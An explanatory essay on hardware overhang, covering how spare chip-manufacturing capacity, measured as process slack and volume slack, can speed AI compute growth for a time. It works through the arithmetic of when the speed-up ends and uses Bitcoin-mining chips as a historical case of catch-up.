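# Hardware overhang: how spare manufacturing capacity speeds up progress for a time, and what ends it

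## What is a hardware overhang, and what counts as spare manufacturing capacity?

A hardware overhang is hardware capability that exists, or that firms could quickly produce, but that nobody yet uses for a given purpose. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the term since at least 2008, mostly about computers, but a similar gap can open up in manufacturing. Suppose a small firm that sells a hearing-aid chip pays for space on a ten-year-old production line because it is cheap and good enough. In those ten years, phone makers have paid for several better generations of factory. Then the hearing-aid market grows, the firm can afford the newest line, and within two years its chip improves as much as phone chips did in ten. Once it has caught up with phone chips, it can improve only as fast as the factories do.

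Extending the trend from those two years would give a forecast that is far too high. So it matters whether AI chip production has also been growing by using factory capacity that other industries paid for.

### Computers waiting for software

In its oldest sense, the term refers to the untapped potential of existing computers rather than to spare factory capacity. In *Hard takeoff*, an essay on how abruptly AI might overtake people, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) compared the processors of the day, which ran two billion steps a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Programmers did not know how to turn that twenty-million-fold advantage into thinking. Yudkowsky argued that if somebody worked out how, the speed of the best thinking on the planet could jump all at once.

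Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises a talk he gave with Carl Shulman and applies the idea to the timing of human-level AI. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level system will run on the largest machine its builders can afford, with little computing left over for a second copy, and further progress can go only as fast as hardware grows. If ideas are the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving for years while researchers look for them, and once they find them, the builders can run many copies at once, or one copy very fast. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that a late arrival would be sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth. Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom's *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) calls the same scenario a "computing overhang" and describes digital minds soon outnumbering humans.

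*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. "Installed-stock overhang" is a convenient label for this sense of the term. In the opposite case, somebody develops the software while the hardware is still expensive, and powerful AI stays rare for a while.

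Much of the definition of a hardware overhang may not apply to the AI of the 2020s. A participant in *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics* (2014), a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that if hardware is cheap and helps, developers will have bought plenty of it well before their system reaches human level, so a large unused stock would be surprising. This is roughly what happened. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, the leaders of most major AI companies have publicly said that they want to buy more chips than they can get. Part of the definition still applies, though, because training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. A company that has just trained a powerful system therefore probably has enough machines to run a great many copies.

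The wiki of the online forum LessWrong instead places the slack in software, defining a computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing machines far more efficiently than the old ones did. In its example, a council of advisers to the US president reported in 2010 that computers had become 43 million times faster at a standard production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. This kind of overhang can exist even when every computer is busy, because a better algorithm would still multiply the work each one gets done.

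### Pauses and larger training runs

People who debate whether governments should pause AI development use the term in yet another sense. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes the worry through a scenario in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for, say, five years, while hardware keeps improving. When the ban is completely lifted, developers can train new systems with far more computing power than before, and capabilities rise quickly towards where the old trend would have put them. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, made a related point in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that reaching artificial general intelligence sooner would probably mean slower progress from there to still more powerful systems, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". People disagree about whether a pause would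 produce a burst of progress.

*Are we in an AI overhang?* (Andy Jones, 2020) compared the cost of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, with the budgets of large technology companies. Computing for GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital goods. Jones thought it entirely plausible that one of them would soon spend a billion dollars or more on a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3.

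Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, later offered much the same idea as the best candidate for a standard meaning: there is a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. But he preferred that people avoid the term or define it each time they used it. He had seen researchers use several definitions, and when he asked friends, the most common answer was that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists, which he thought was a useless definition. One reason, given in the discussion under his post, is that very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the claim is empty until someone specifies the methods. One commenter objected that Stein-Perlman's own proposal had little to do with how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, which was what Bostrom had used the term for. The proposal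 does depart from that earlier usage, but it has the advantage that people can check it against budgets and chip orders.

Jones had already estimated that GPT-3 took about 500 GPU-years (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip on which most AI runs). That many GPUs was about 1 per cent of what Nvidia, the leading designer, sold to data centres in a quarter. A run a hundred times larger would therefore use up a whole quarter's sales, and several companies attempting one at the same time could exhaust the supply. Nvidia's suppliers could raise production, but Jones thought this would be hard to do within months. The slack he had found was therefore in budgets, and turning it into computing power depended on factories making more chips.

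### How an AI chip is made

*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging, after which manufacturers usually build the finished chips into servers. Design produces a blueprint. Nvidia is the best-known designer, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own chips, but Epoch AI notes that most of these companies do not manufacture what they design. They send the blueprints to Taiwan, mainly to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company).

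TSMC makes many copies of a chip side by side on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and measures the capacity of its factories, or fabs, in wafers per month. A lithography machine prints each layer of the chips by projecting the pattern on a plate, called a reticle, onto one patch of the wafer at a time. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV lithography machines. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. TSMC's N3 node is newer than its N5 node and fits more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area.

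A saw then cuts the finished wafer into pieces called dies. In ordinary production, a die can't be larger than the area the machine prints in one exposure, which is about the size of a postage stamp. Engineers call this maximum the reticle limit, and All About Circuits, a trade site, says it was a major obstacle to faster chips until recently. Manufacturers can get around it by joining dies together. Each GPU in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, announced in 2024, consists of two dies at the reticle limit. Nvidia says the link between them carries 10 terabytes a second, fast enough for programmers to treat the pair as one chip.

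A fast processor also needs a fast supply of data, so stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor dies. HBM makers include the Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung. Nvidia's H100, from the generation before Blackwell, has room for six stacks, though two of its three versions use only five. Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of HBM.

Packaging joins a chip's processor dies to its memory. In TSMC's advanced method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck in the supply of AI chips, from late 2024 to early 2025. Economists would call processor dies, memory and packaging complementary inputs, because an AI chip needs all of them and a shortage of one caps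 output however plentiful the others are.

### Process slack and volume slack

Spare manufacturing capability comes in two forms, which we'll call process slack and volume slack. Nobody in the industry uses these terms.

Process slack is the gap between what the best available manufacturing process allows and what a product uses. The hearing-aid firm had a lot of it, while Nvidia's flagship AI chip, Blackwell, has less. TSMC makes Blackwell on a custom process called 4NP, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* groups with the N5 nodes. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new Blackwell AI GPU raises some tricky questions* noted at the launch that Nvidia had not moved to the newer N3 nodes. Blackwell thus appeared one full node behind TSMC's best.

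Nvidia may not have been able to use all of that slack. According to The Next Platform, a trade publication, the company was unable to use the 3-nanometre process (N3) for Blackwell. A process that makes small phone chips well may not yet suit dies at the reticle limit. Slack should therefore be measured against the best process a designer could have bought for that kind of chip at the time. By this stricter measure, Blackwell may have had little process slack at launch, because the slack became useful only once N3 was ready for that kind of chip.

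Volume slack is existing factory capacity that now makes other goods but could switch to the product in question. The factories may already be running at full capacity on phone and laptop processors, in which case AI firms get the capacity by taking it from other customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* reports that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic, the kind of silicon that goes into processors. They could in principle take many more processor wafers from other customers, but hardly any more packaging or HBM.

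So one has to measure volume slack part by part, because a chip can have plenty in one part and none in another. There can also be slack one step back in the supply chain. HBM is a specialised form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, so a memory maker short of HBM can convert lines that now make DRAM for laptops. But other customers do not simply give up their capacity. Metavert's *Semiconductor Fabrication* lists Apple and Qualcomm among the firms that compete with Nvidia for TSMC's wafers.

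### Chip quality, chip quantity and AI capability

Process slack gives better chips, and volume slack gives more of them. The two multiply:

*computing power produced in a year = number of chips × performance of each chip*

If the performance of each chip doubles in a year and the number of chips made triples, the industry produces six times as much computing power as it did the year before. Either factor can grow quickly while the other does not grow at all. For example, a shortage of wafers or memory can limit the number of chips made in the same year that a new design makes each one much faster.

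Better chips and more chips are harder to separate than the formula suggests. A Blackwell GPU outperforms a single-die GPU partly because it has two dies. If a wafer yields sixty good dies of the largest size, it can supply sixty single-die GPUs or thirty Blackwells, so some of the apparent improvement in quality comes from using more silicon per GPU. Chip counts are also imprecise because, as Epoch AI points out, two AI chips can need very different amounts of HBM, and we can't tell from the number of chips sold which component is short.

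Neither factor measures how capable AI systems are. The capability developers get from a given amount of computing depends on their algorithms and varies a good deal. Sandberg observed in 2010 that a billionfold growth in hardware capacity since 1970 had brought no equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Yudkowsky guessed that a self-improving AI of middling design, given 10,000 times the computing power, might improve itself only ten times faster. Both were writing before deep learning gave developers a fairly dependable way to get better systems from more computing. The link is now tighter than they had reason to expect, but it is still loose. A new algorithm can raise capability without any new chips. Chip output can also surge without making a company's AI more capable, since a company that doubles its stock of chips may use all the new ones to serve more customers with its existing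 model.

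## Why does spare capacity speed progress up, and why does the effect end?

Spare capacity speeds up progress because a chip designer can take over a running production line far sooner than anyone can build a new one. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the dies for an AI chip roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. If a design is ready, switching production from phone processors to AI processors can therefore increase AI chip sales within months, whereas a new fab takes years. The effect ends because a designer can take over each line only once.

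### The growth identity

Since some GPUs contain twice as much silicon as others, it is cleaner to measure quantity by wafer area than by number of chips:

*new AI computing power per year = performance per unit of wafer area × total wafer area × AI's share of that area*

Total wafer area here means the area of all wafers that fabs produce in a year on processes advanced enough for AI chips, whoever buys them. Process slack lets performance per area grow unusually fast, and volume slack lets AI's share of the total area do the same.

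Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes it easy to see how much each factor contributes. If "growth" means this year's value divided by last year's, then:

*ln(growth in AI computing) = ln(growth in performance per area) + ln(growth in total area) + ln(growth in AI's share)*

Suppose that in one year performance per area improves by 35 per cent, total area grows by 10 per cent, and AI's share of that area rises by half, from 12 to 18 per cent. AI computing output then grows by a factor of 1.35 × 1.10 × 1.5, or about 2.2. In natural logarithms, this is 0.300 + 0.095 + 0.405 = 0.80, so about half of the growth comes from wafers that would otherwise have gone to other customers.

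AI's share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its rise can multiply output by at most 100 per cent divided by the starting share. From a starting share of 12 per cent, the limit is a factor of 8.3, however much AI firms spend. Performance per area and total area have no such arithmetic limit, although physics and finance may impose one.

### A worked example with volume slack

Take as the starting share the 12 per cent of advanced logic that, by Epoch AI's estimate, the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025. Assume that AI's wafer use grows 65 per cent a year and total capacity 10 per cent. The share then grows by a factor of 1.65 ÷ 1.10 = 1.5 each year, from 12 per cent to 18, 27, 41, 61 and 91. It reaches 100 per cent after:

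*ln(1 ÷ 0.12) ÷ ln(1.65 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 5.2 years*

By then AI chips use nearly 14 times as much wafer area as at the start. Wafers taken from other products account for a factor of 8.3, and new capacity for a factor of only 1.6. After that, AI's wafer use can grow only as fast as total capacity, so its growth drops from 65 per cent a year to 10 per cent. If performance per area keeps improving by 35 per cent a year, the doubling time of AI computing output rises from ten months to 21.

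AI's share of wafer production is the number to watch for signs that the speed-up is about to end. Chip output alone gives no warning, because in this example AI's wafer use grows by 65 per cent a year right up to the end.

AI developers would feel the slowdown more gradually, because they run their systems on all the chips they have bought over the years. If nobody retires old chips, the total stock of AI computing power grows 2.2-fold in the last year of the burst, 1.8-fold in the next and 1.7-fold in the one after. Annual growth then gradually slows towards 1.5-fold.

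A larger reserve delays the end surprisingly little. If AI chips start with 5 per cent of the wafers, they have room to grow 20-fold relative to total capacity instead of 8.3-fold, yet they reach 100 per cent after 7.4 years, only about two years later. Doubling the reserve buys 1.7 years. The growth rates matter at least as much:

| Starting share | Yearly growth in AI wafer use | Yearly growth in total capacity | Years until the share reaches 100% |
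|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 65% | 10% | 5.2 |
| 5% | 65% | 10% | 7.4 |
| 12% | 82% | 10% | 4.2 |
| 12% | 65% | 15% | 5.9 |
| 12% | 65% | 5.4% | 4.7 |
| 12% | 30% | 10% | 12.7 |

The 65 per cent figure comes from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. *Compute Forecast* predicts that wafer limits will slow growth in AI chip production to about 25 per cent a year after 2027. The 65 per cent figure may be too low for the recent past. According to The Star's *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026), TSMC expects wafer demand for AI accelerators to rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, which works out at 82 per cent a year.

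The growth rate of total capacity depends on which fabs one counts. Dean puts it at about 15 per cent a year for TSMC's N5 and N3 lines. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that shipments of all silicon wafers grew only 5.4 per cent in 2025. TSMC projects that capacity for its 2-nanometre node and its successor, A16, will grow 70 per cent a year from 2026 to 2028. A customer whose orders for those nodes grew 65 per cent a year would see its share of that capacity fall slightly. But a new node starts from almost nothing, so its early growth is a poor guide to how fast the whole industry can expand.

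AI firms' share of the world's advanced wafers will probably stop short of 100 per cent. If phone and laptop makers keep half of the wafers, the burst in the first row of the table ends after 3.5 years instead of 5.2. The burst should also end less abruptly than calculated, because AI firms take an extra 6 per cent of the wafers in the first year of the example and an extra 30 per cent in the fifth, and the remaining customers are likely to be those who will pay most to keep their supply.

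Some parts of the industry are much closer to the ceiling than the 12 per cent suggests. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI accounts for just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026, rising to 86 per cent in 2027. Taking every remaining N3 wafer would then increase AI's supply by only 16 per cent.

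### A worked example with process slack

Suppose a product lags five process generations behind the best available, and its maker catches up in three years. Each generation makes the chip 1.5 times as good, and a new one arrives every two years. While the maker is catching up, the best process moves on by another one and a half generations, so the product advances 6.5 generations in three years:

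*during catch-up: 1.5^(6.5 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.4 times better each year*

*afterwards: 1.5^(1 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.22 times better each year*

Over the three years, the product improves about 14-fold. Closing the gap contributes a factor of 7.6, and advances in the best process contribute a factor of 1.8. A forecaster who extended the trend for three more years would predict another 14-fold improvement, but the product would improve only 1.8-fold. The forecast would be too high by a factor of 7.6, the size of the gap that the maker has already closed. Bitcoin-mining chips are the best-known example of this kind of catch-up.

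The size of the gap determines the total gain, but the burst looks more dramatic when the maker redesigns the product faster. If the maker spread the same catch-up over ten years, the product would improve about 1.5-fold a year, and few people would notice anything unusual.

Process slack also differs from volume slack in that it comes back regularly. TSMC and its suppliers introduce a new process generation every two years, and a product that skips two generations builds up slack worth a factor of 2.25. Volume slack comes back only if AI firms give up some of their share of the wafers.

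### Three ways a burst ends

In both worked examples, the burst of growth ends because the spare capacity runs out. Growth then continues more slowly, at the rate at which other people's investment improves or enlarges the factories.

A burst can also stop while plenty of slack remains, because a complementary input runs short. The number of AI chips that manufacturers can finish is the minimum over the inputs:

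*AI chips = the smallest of: dies ÷ dies per chip; memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip; packaging capacity ÷ packaging per chip*

The four largest designers used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and packaging in 2025, so buying all the rest would have let them make at most about 11 per cent more chips of the same kind. The world's supply of advanced logic would have been enough for eight times as many. Ordering more wafers alone would have left them with dies they could not package.

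Packaging and memory therefore limited how fast AI firms could use the spare wafers. Epoch AI uses industry estimates that put CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase. If a complementary input grows more slowly, the burst is milder and lasts longer. If packaging let AI's wafer use grow only 30 per cent a year, AI's share of wafers would take 12.7 years to reach 100 per cent (last row of the table), but the gain from the rising share would still be 8.3-fold.

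Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes logic wafers, packaging and HBM as all in tight supply since 2023, so even for logic wafers, AI firms had spare capacity only in the sense that they could outbid other customers for it. The shortage can also shift from one input to another, or hit several at once. In July 2026, TSMC still described packaging as tight enough to limit its customers' growth, according to Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*. SemiAnalysis expected demand on the N3 lines to exceed their nominal capacity in the second half of that year.

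Finally, a burst can end at a physical limit. In the process example, the product keeps improving 1.22-fold a year because the best process keeps improving. If transistors could shrink no further, gains from that source would stop for every firm, including those that had never lagged behind. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models this by capping improvements in a GPU's features at the limits of miniaturisation. It also cites a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra that the price of computing will level off after improving about a millionfold from its 2020 level. Her estimate includes gains from specialised designs and cheaper production as well as smaller transistors.

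### Are lasting trends themselves built from one-time gains?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, is wary of singling out some gains as one-time. He thinks Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, is probably made up largely of such gains, and that different people notice different ones at different times. If a trend made of finite gains has lasted for decades, spotting one that is about to run out is weak evidence that the trend will end, because engineers may be about to find the next.

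The history of technology supports this objection. Each design of particle accelerator raised beam energy exponentially until it reached a limit and another design took over. According to *Big and Small* (2010), the successive designs together also followed a smooth exponential, raising beam energy ten-billion-fold in 60 years. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews measurements of many technologies and concludes that performance improves exponentially over the long term, although short stretches can look like S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. The futurist Ray Kurzweil went further, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), and held that technology as a whole advances by "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last.

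This record partly reflects selection, since people are more likely to collect data on trends that have lasted and to name laws after them, but the replacements are real. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a LessWrong writer's review of his own forecasts, notes that the chip industry's roadmap has postponed one target for finer wiring from 2028 to 2033. It attributes the delay partly to better packaging and layouts, which have made finer wiring less urgent. The writer could not decide whether scaling had plateaued or engineers had kept finding easier gains.

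Economists see the same problem in national accounts. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, splits the growth since 1950 into parts by the same method of adding logarithms. More schooling supplied about 0.5 percentage points a year, a larger share of people in work 0.2, a larger share of workers in research 0.7, and better matching of people to jobs 0.3. Each of these has a ceiling, since people can't spend more than their whole lives in school and the share of workers in research can't exceed 100 per cent. Population growth supplied the remaining 0.3, and is the only part that can continue indefinitely in Jones's model.

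So more than 80 per cent of this very steady growth came from gains that cannot go on for ever. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, had reached a similar result and warned that even the recent past could be a poor guide to future growth. An earlier paper by Jones, *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, explains that growth can look this steady because an economy can hold a constant rate above its long-run rate for as long as schooling and the share of researchers keep rising.

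Nesov is therefore probably right about what makes up a trend, but a trend may not survive the loss of a particular part. Jones's factors also changed slowly. Schooling rose by about a year per decade, so the economy could rely on it for most of a century. When a share grows by half every year, engineers have far less time to find a replacement.

Moore's law provides a good test, because Intel co-founder Gordon Moore tried to separate the causes of the trend while it was still running. The number of components on the most complex chips doubled every year between 1959 and 1975, growing about 65,000-fold. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of packing components together with less wasted space.

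Moore saw no sign that larger chips or finer lines would stop increasing the number of components per chip. But the newest memory chips had almost no empty space left, and he thought cleverer design could raise the count by at most another factor of four. He predicted that by the end of the decade the count would double every two years instead of every year.

Twenty years later, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore reported that the slowdown had come immediately. He had allowed five more years of fast growth because he knew that Intel had denser memory chips of the same type on the way, but stray radiation from the packaging material corrupted their data, and they never reached the market. Growth since 1975 had stayed very close to the combined rate of gains from larger chips and finer lines. No new source of gains replaced cleverness, although the slower trend continued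 for decades.

Moore gave less weight to predictions that progress would reach a limit. He recalled that he and others had doubted that conventional optics could print lines finer than one micron, but the industry went on to print much finer ones. Moore could measure how much room remained when he said cleverness was running out, whereas the one-micron prediction was based on engineers not yet knowing how to go further, which they often work out later.

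This suggests that a gain is one-time if it closes a gap whose size we can calculate today, such as the empty space on a chip, the number of generations a chip is behind the best manufacturing process, or the share of wafers not yet used for AI. A gain is renewable if making it this year leaves a similar opportunity next year, though someone has to pay for each renewal and the cost may rise. Jones reports that doubling chip density took 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

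The most useful check is to remove the factor and see how fast the rest is growing, as Moore did. In the volume example, without the rise in AI's share, computing output would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. To keep the old pace, performance per area would have to double every year instead of rising by 35 per cent, or total wafer capacity would have to grow by 65 per cent a year instead of 10. Either is possible in principle, but anyone who expects the trend to continue should be able to say which will happen and roughly how.

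Total wafer capacity has a similar but more distant limit. Moore noted in 1995 that chip sales had been about 0.1 per cent of world output in 1986 and that, on the same trend, they would reach 1 per cent by about 2005, 10 per cent by about 2025 and 100 per cent by the middle of the century. "Clearly industry growth has to roll off," he said. Growth has since slowed, and Deloitte's forecast implies chip sales of about $1 trillion in 2026, or roughly 1 per cent of world output.

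### Why supply may overshoot

When AI firms can no longer take wafers from other customers, they will offer more money for new wafers, and chip makers will want to build more fabs. But a fab ordered during the shortage opens years later, when demand may have changed.

Suppose AI firms have taken over all the suitable capacity and still want 65 per cent more wafers each year. If a fab takes three years to build, chip makers who trust that trend must expand to 4.5 times today's capacity. If demand instead grows 25 per cent a year, it will only have doubled when the fabs open, and more than half of the capacity will stand idle.

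Several things make such an error more likely. Rival manufacturers see the same high prices and may all start building at once. Customers who fear a shortage have reason to order more than they need, which makes demand look higher than it is. Nvidia and AMD also hold stocks of materials and unfinished chips for expected sales. If sales slow, they can use up those stocks before ordering more, so orders to the fabs can fall faster than sales do.

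Chip makers know all this and often err towards caution, which prolongs the shortage instead. Creative Strategies looked back on an August 2023 forecast that CoWoS capacity would be 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 and that a packaging bottleneck was unlikely after 2024. By January 2025, a newer forecast put capacity at more than 80,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, around three times as many. An equally large error in the other direction would cause a serious glut.

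TSMC plans to build nine phases of fabs and packaging plants in 2026 and expects its CoWoS capacity to grow more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027. Whether this new capacity is too much or too little will depend mainly on demand in the years when the plants open.

A glut would create a new overhang. Most of a fab's cost is sunk once it is built and equipped, so its owner does better to sell wafers cheaply than to leave the lines idle. Dean cites reports that TSMC's N5 and N3 lines at times ran at as little as 70 per cent of capacity, so AI firms could have bought wafers without outbidding anyone. If chip makers overbuild for AI, the next burst of progress could start with cheap, idle fabs, whether they make AI chips or something else.

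## What happened when earlier chips caught up with the best factories?

Bitcoin-mining chips followed a similar path to the hearing-aid chip in the opening example. Their makers started on old production lines in January 2013 and reached the newest by mid-2015, and by 2016 the best machines used about a hundredth of the energy per calculation. After that, mining chips improved only about as fast as other chips. Processor clock speeds also rose quickly for years and then stalled, but heat stopped that rise while plenty of slack remained.

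### From graphics cards to dedicated mining chips

Bitcoin is a digital currency with a shared ledger of payments. Machines called miners compete to add each new block of payments to the ledger, and the winner receives newly created bitcoins. A miner combines the block's data with a trial number, runs the result through a fixed scrambling function, and checks whether the output, called a hash, falls below a target. Nobody knows a shortcut, so miners try as many numbers as they can. The network resets the target about every two weeks to keep the average time between blocks at ten minutes, so each machine earns less as rivals add better ones.

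This gives miners a strong reason to upgrade quickly. In *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*, Taylor (2017) calculated that a typical machine earned about 57 per cent of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months. The owner would unplug it once its earnings no longer covered its electricity.

Bitcoin miners used ordinary processors from 2009 and switched to graphics cards from autumn 2010. From June 2011, some used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that a buyer can reconfigure. The first application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) for mining, which can do nothing else, followed in January 2013. *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (Song and Aste, 2020) lists the most efficient machine available at each date up to March 2020. The last row of the table comes from TheEnergyMag's *The Hidden Message of Bitmain’s S23 Rollout* (2025) and covers a machine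 that Bitmain planned to ship in early 2026.

| Date | Machine | Kind of chip | Joules per trillion hashes | Improvement per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | ATI 5870M | Graphics chip | 264,550 | |
| August 2011 | X6500 | FPGA | 43,000 | 2.6-fold |
| January 2013 | Avalon | ASIC, 110 nm | 9,351 | 3.1-fold |
| October 2013 | KnCMiner Jupiter | ASIC, 28 nm | 1,484 | 11-fold |
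| September 2014 | ASICMiner BE300 | ASIC | 187 | 9-fold |
| June 2016 | Antminer S9 | ASIC, 16 nm | 98 | 1.5-fold |
| March 2020 | Antminer S19 Pro | ASIC | 30 | 1.4-fold |
| Early 2026 | Antminer S23 Hydro | ASIC | 9.7 | 1.2-fold |

Ordinary processors used far more energy per hash than anything in the table. *An Analysis of Energy Consumption and Carbon Footprints of Cryptocurrencies* (2022) puts one at 9 million joules per trillion hashes.

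Process nodes in this period were named by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer nodes. The move to ASICs took mining back to much older nodes but still saved a lot of energy. According to Taylor, a 130 nm chip from the Chinese company ASICMiner was 40 times as energy-efficient as a 28 nm graphics chip from AMD. That gain came from leaving out everything a miner doesn't need, which could happen only once. But the new chips were about four process generations behind the graphics chips they replaced, so their makers could now catch up by moving to newer nodes.

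The first ASIC makers probably chose old nodes because they had little money. ASICMiner raised about $160,000 by selling shares online. Its American rival Butterfly Labs chose the 65 nm node, where a set of masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, cost about $500,000. The price of a bitcoin then rose from a peak of $266 in April 2013 to $1,242 in November, and venture capitalists began to fund mining start-ups. BitFury reached 55 nm in mid-2013, KnCMiner 28 nm by October, and other makers 16 nm by mid-2015. Each generation traditionally makes a chip's features about 0.7 times as long, so going from 130 to 16 nm meant advancing about six generations. The mining industry did this in two and a half years, instead of the twelve it would have taken at the usual rate of one generation every two years.

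### Before and after the catch-up

The energy efficiency of Bitcoin mining machines improved 3.8-fold a year from the Avalon machine of January 2013 to the Antminer S9 of June 2016, then 1.36-fold a year from the S9 to the S19 Pro. *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (2020) dates some of the steps differently but shows a similar total gain over the first period, from 100 million hashes per joule in January 2013 to 10 billion in December 2015.

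Graphics chips provide a benchmark for how fast chips in general were improving. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that the energy efficiency of graphics chips in video games improved between 4.5-fold and 7.5-fold from 2011 to 2017, or 1.28-fold to 1.40-fold a year. That period includes all of the burst in mining chips. Chips in general had no such burst at the time, and once mining chips had caught up, their rate of improvement fell into the same range.

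The burst was also shorter than the 3.8-fold average suggests. Efficiency improved about tenfold a year for the first 20 months, but had slowed to 1.5-fold a year by the time 16 nm miners arrived. After that, the makers had to wait for new manufacturing processes like everybody else. The best machine of February 2018 was 6 per cent more efficient than the S9 of June 2016. Within the next three months, a new model nearly halved the energy per hash.

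Avalon's first mining ASIC drew 600 watts to compute 66 billion hashes a second, or about 9,100 joules per trillion hashes. TheEnergyMag puts the first mining ASIC at 1,200 joules per trillion, which would make the burst look much milder, but that figure fits the machines of late 2013.

Song and Aste fitted a single exponential curve to all their data, from the processors of 2007 to the ASICs of 2020, and found that efficiency had doubled every ten months on average. They did not use the curve as a forecast. If the trend had continued from March 2020 to early 2026, efficiency would have improved about 135-fold over that period, but it improved only about threefold.

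Growth in the network's total output also slowed. Song and Aste found that the number of hashes computed per day doubled every 38 days between early 2013 and early 2015, and then every 198 days until early 2020. Even a tenfold yearly gain in chip efficiency accounts for only about a third of the earlier growth (in logarithms). The rest came from miners running more machines and using more electricity. Because the price of bitcoin soared in 2013 and then fell back, growth would probably have slowed sharply even if the chips had kept improving.

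Slower progress has changed the business. During the burst, each new generation of ASICs soon made the previous one unprofitable. By contrast, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* estimates that mining hardware used 28.2 joules per trillion hashes in June 2024. If this is an average over the machines in use, as it appears to be, the typical machine was about as efficient as the best one of four years earlier. Rival makers' machines have also become similar in efficiency. In 2025, five makers released machines in the low teens of joules per trillion hashes, according to TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026).

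### Better transistors or better design?

In 2013 a well-designed chip could still be more efficient than one made with a newer process. Butterfly Labs' 65 nm chip used about 6 joules per billion hashes, because it drew four to eight times more power than the company had expected. BitFury's chip, on the slightly newer 55 nm node, used 0.8 joules. The newer 28 nm chips from HashFast and CoinTerra used more than 1.1 joules, and Taylor counts this among the reasons both companies went out of business. So the hundredfold improvement may not have come mainly from catching up with the best factories.

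Fuchs and Wentzlaff set out to separate the two. From the data sheets of 1,612 processors and 1,001 graphics chips, they built a model that predicts how much computing a chip should deliver given its process node, size, clock frequency and power budget. They then compared the predicted improvement between two chips with the actual one:

*specialisation return = actual improvement ÷ improvement expected from the transistors*

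If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one, and a factor of eight comes from having more and better transistors, the remaining factor of 1.25 counts as the designers' contribution.

Between late 2012 and mid-2016, the hash rate of mining ASICs per square millimetre of chip rose 510-fold. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute a factor of 307 to better transistors and only 1.7 to better design. On a logarithmic scale, transistors account for 92 per cent of the gain. For energy efficiency, the specialisation return rose among the earliest ASICs and again among the latest, but it fell sharply in between, when makers went from 110 to 28 nm in 15 months, faster than designers could learn to use the new processes well.

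The exact split between transistors and design is uncertain because it depends on a model fitted to processors and graphics chips, whereas mining chips run at unusually low voltages. But transistors account for so much of the improvement that a moderate error would not change the result. Design explains little of the improvement over time, though it explains much of the difference between rival machines in 2013.

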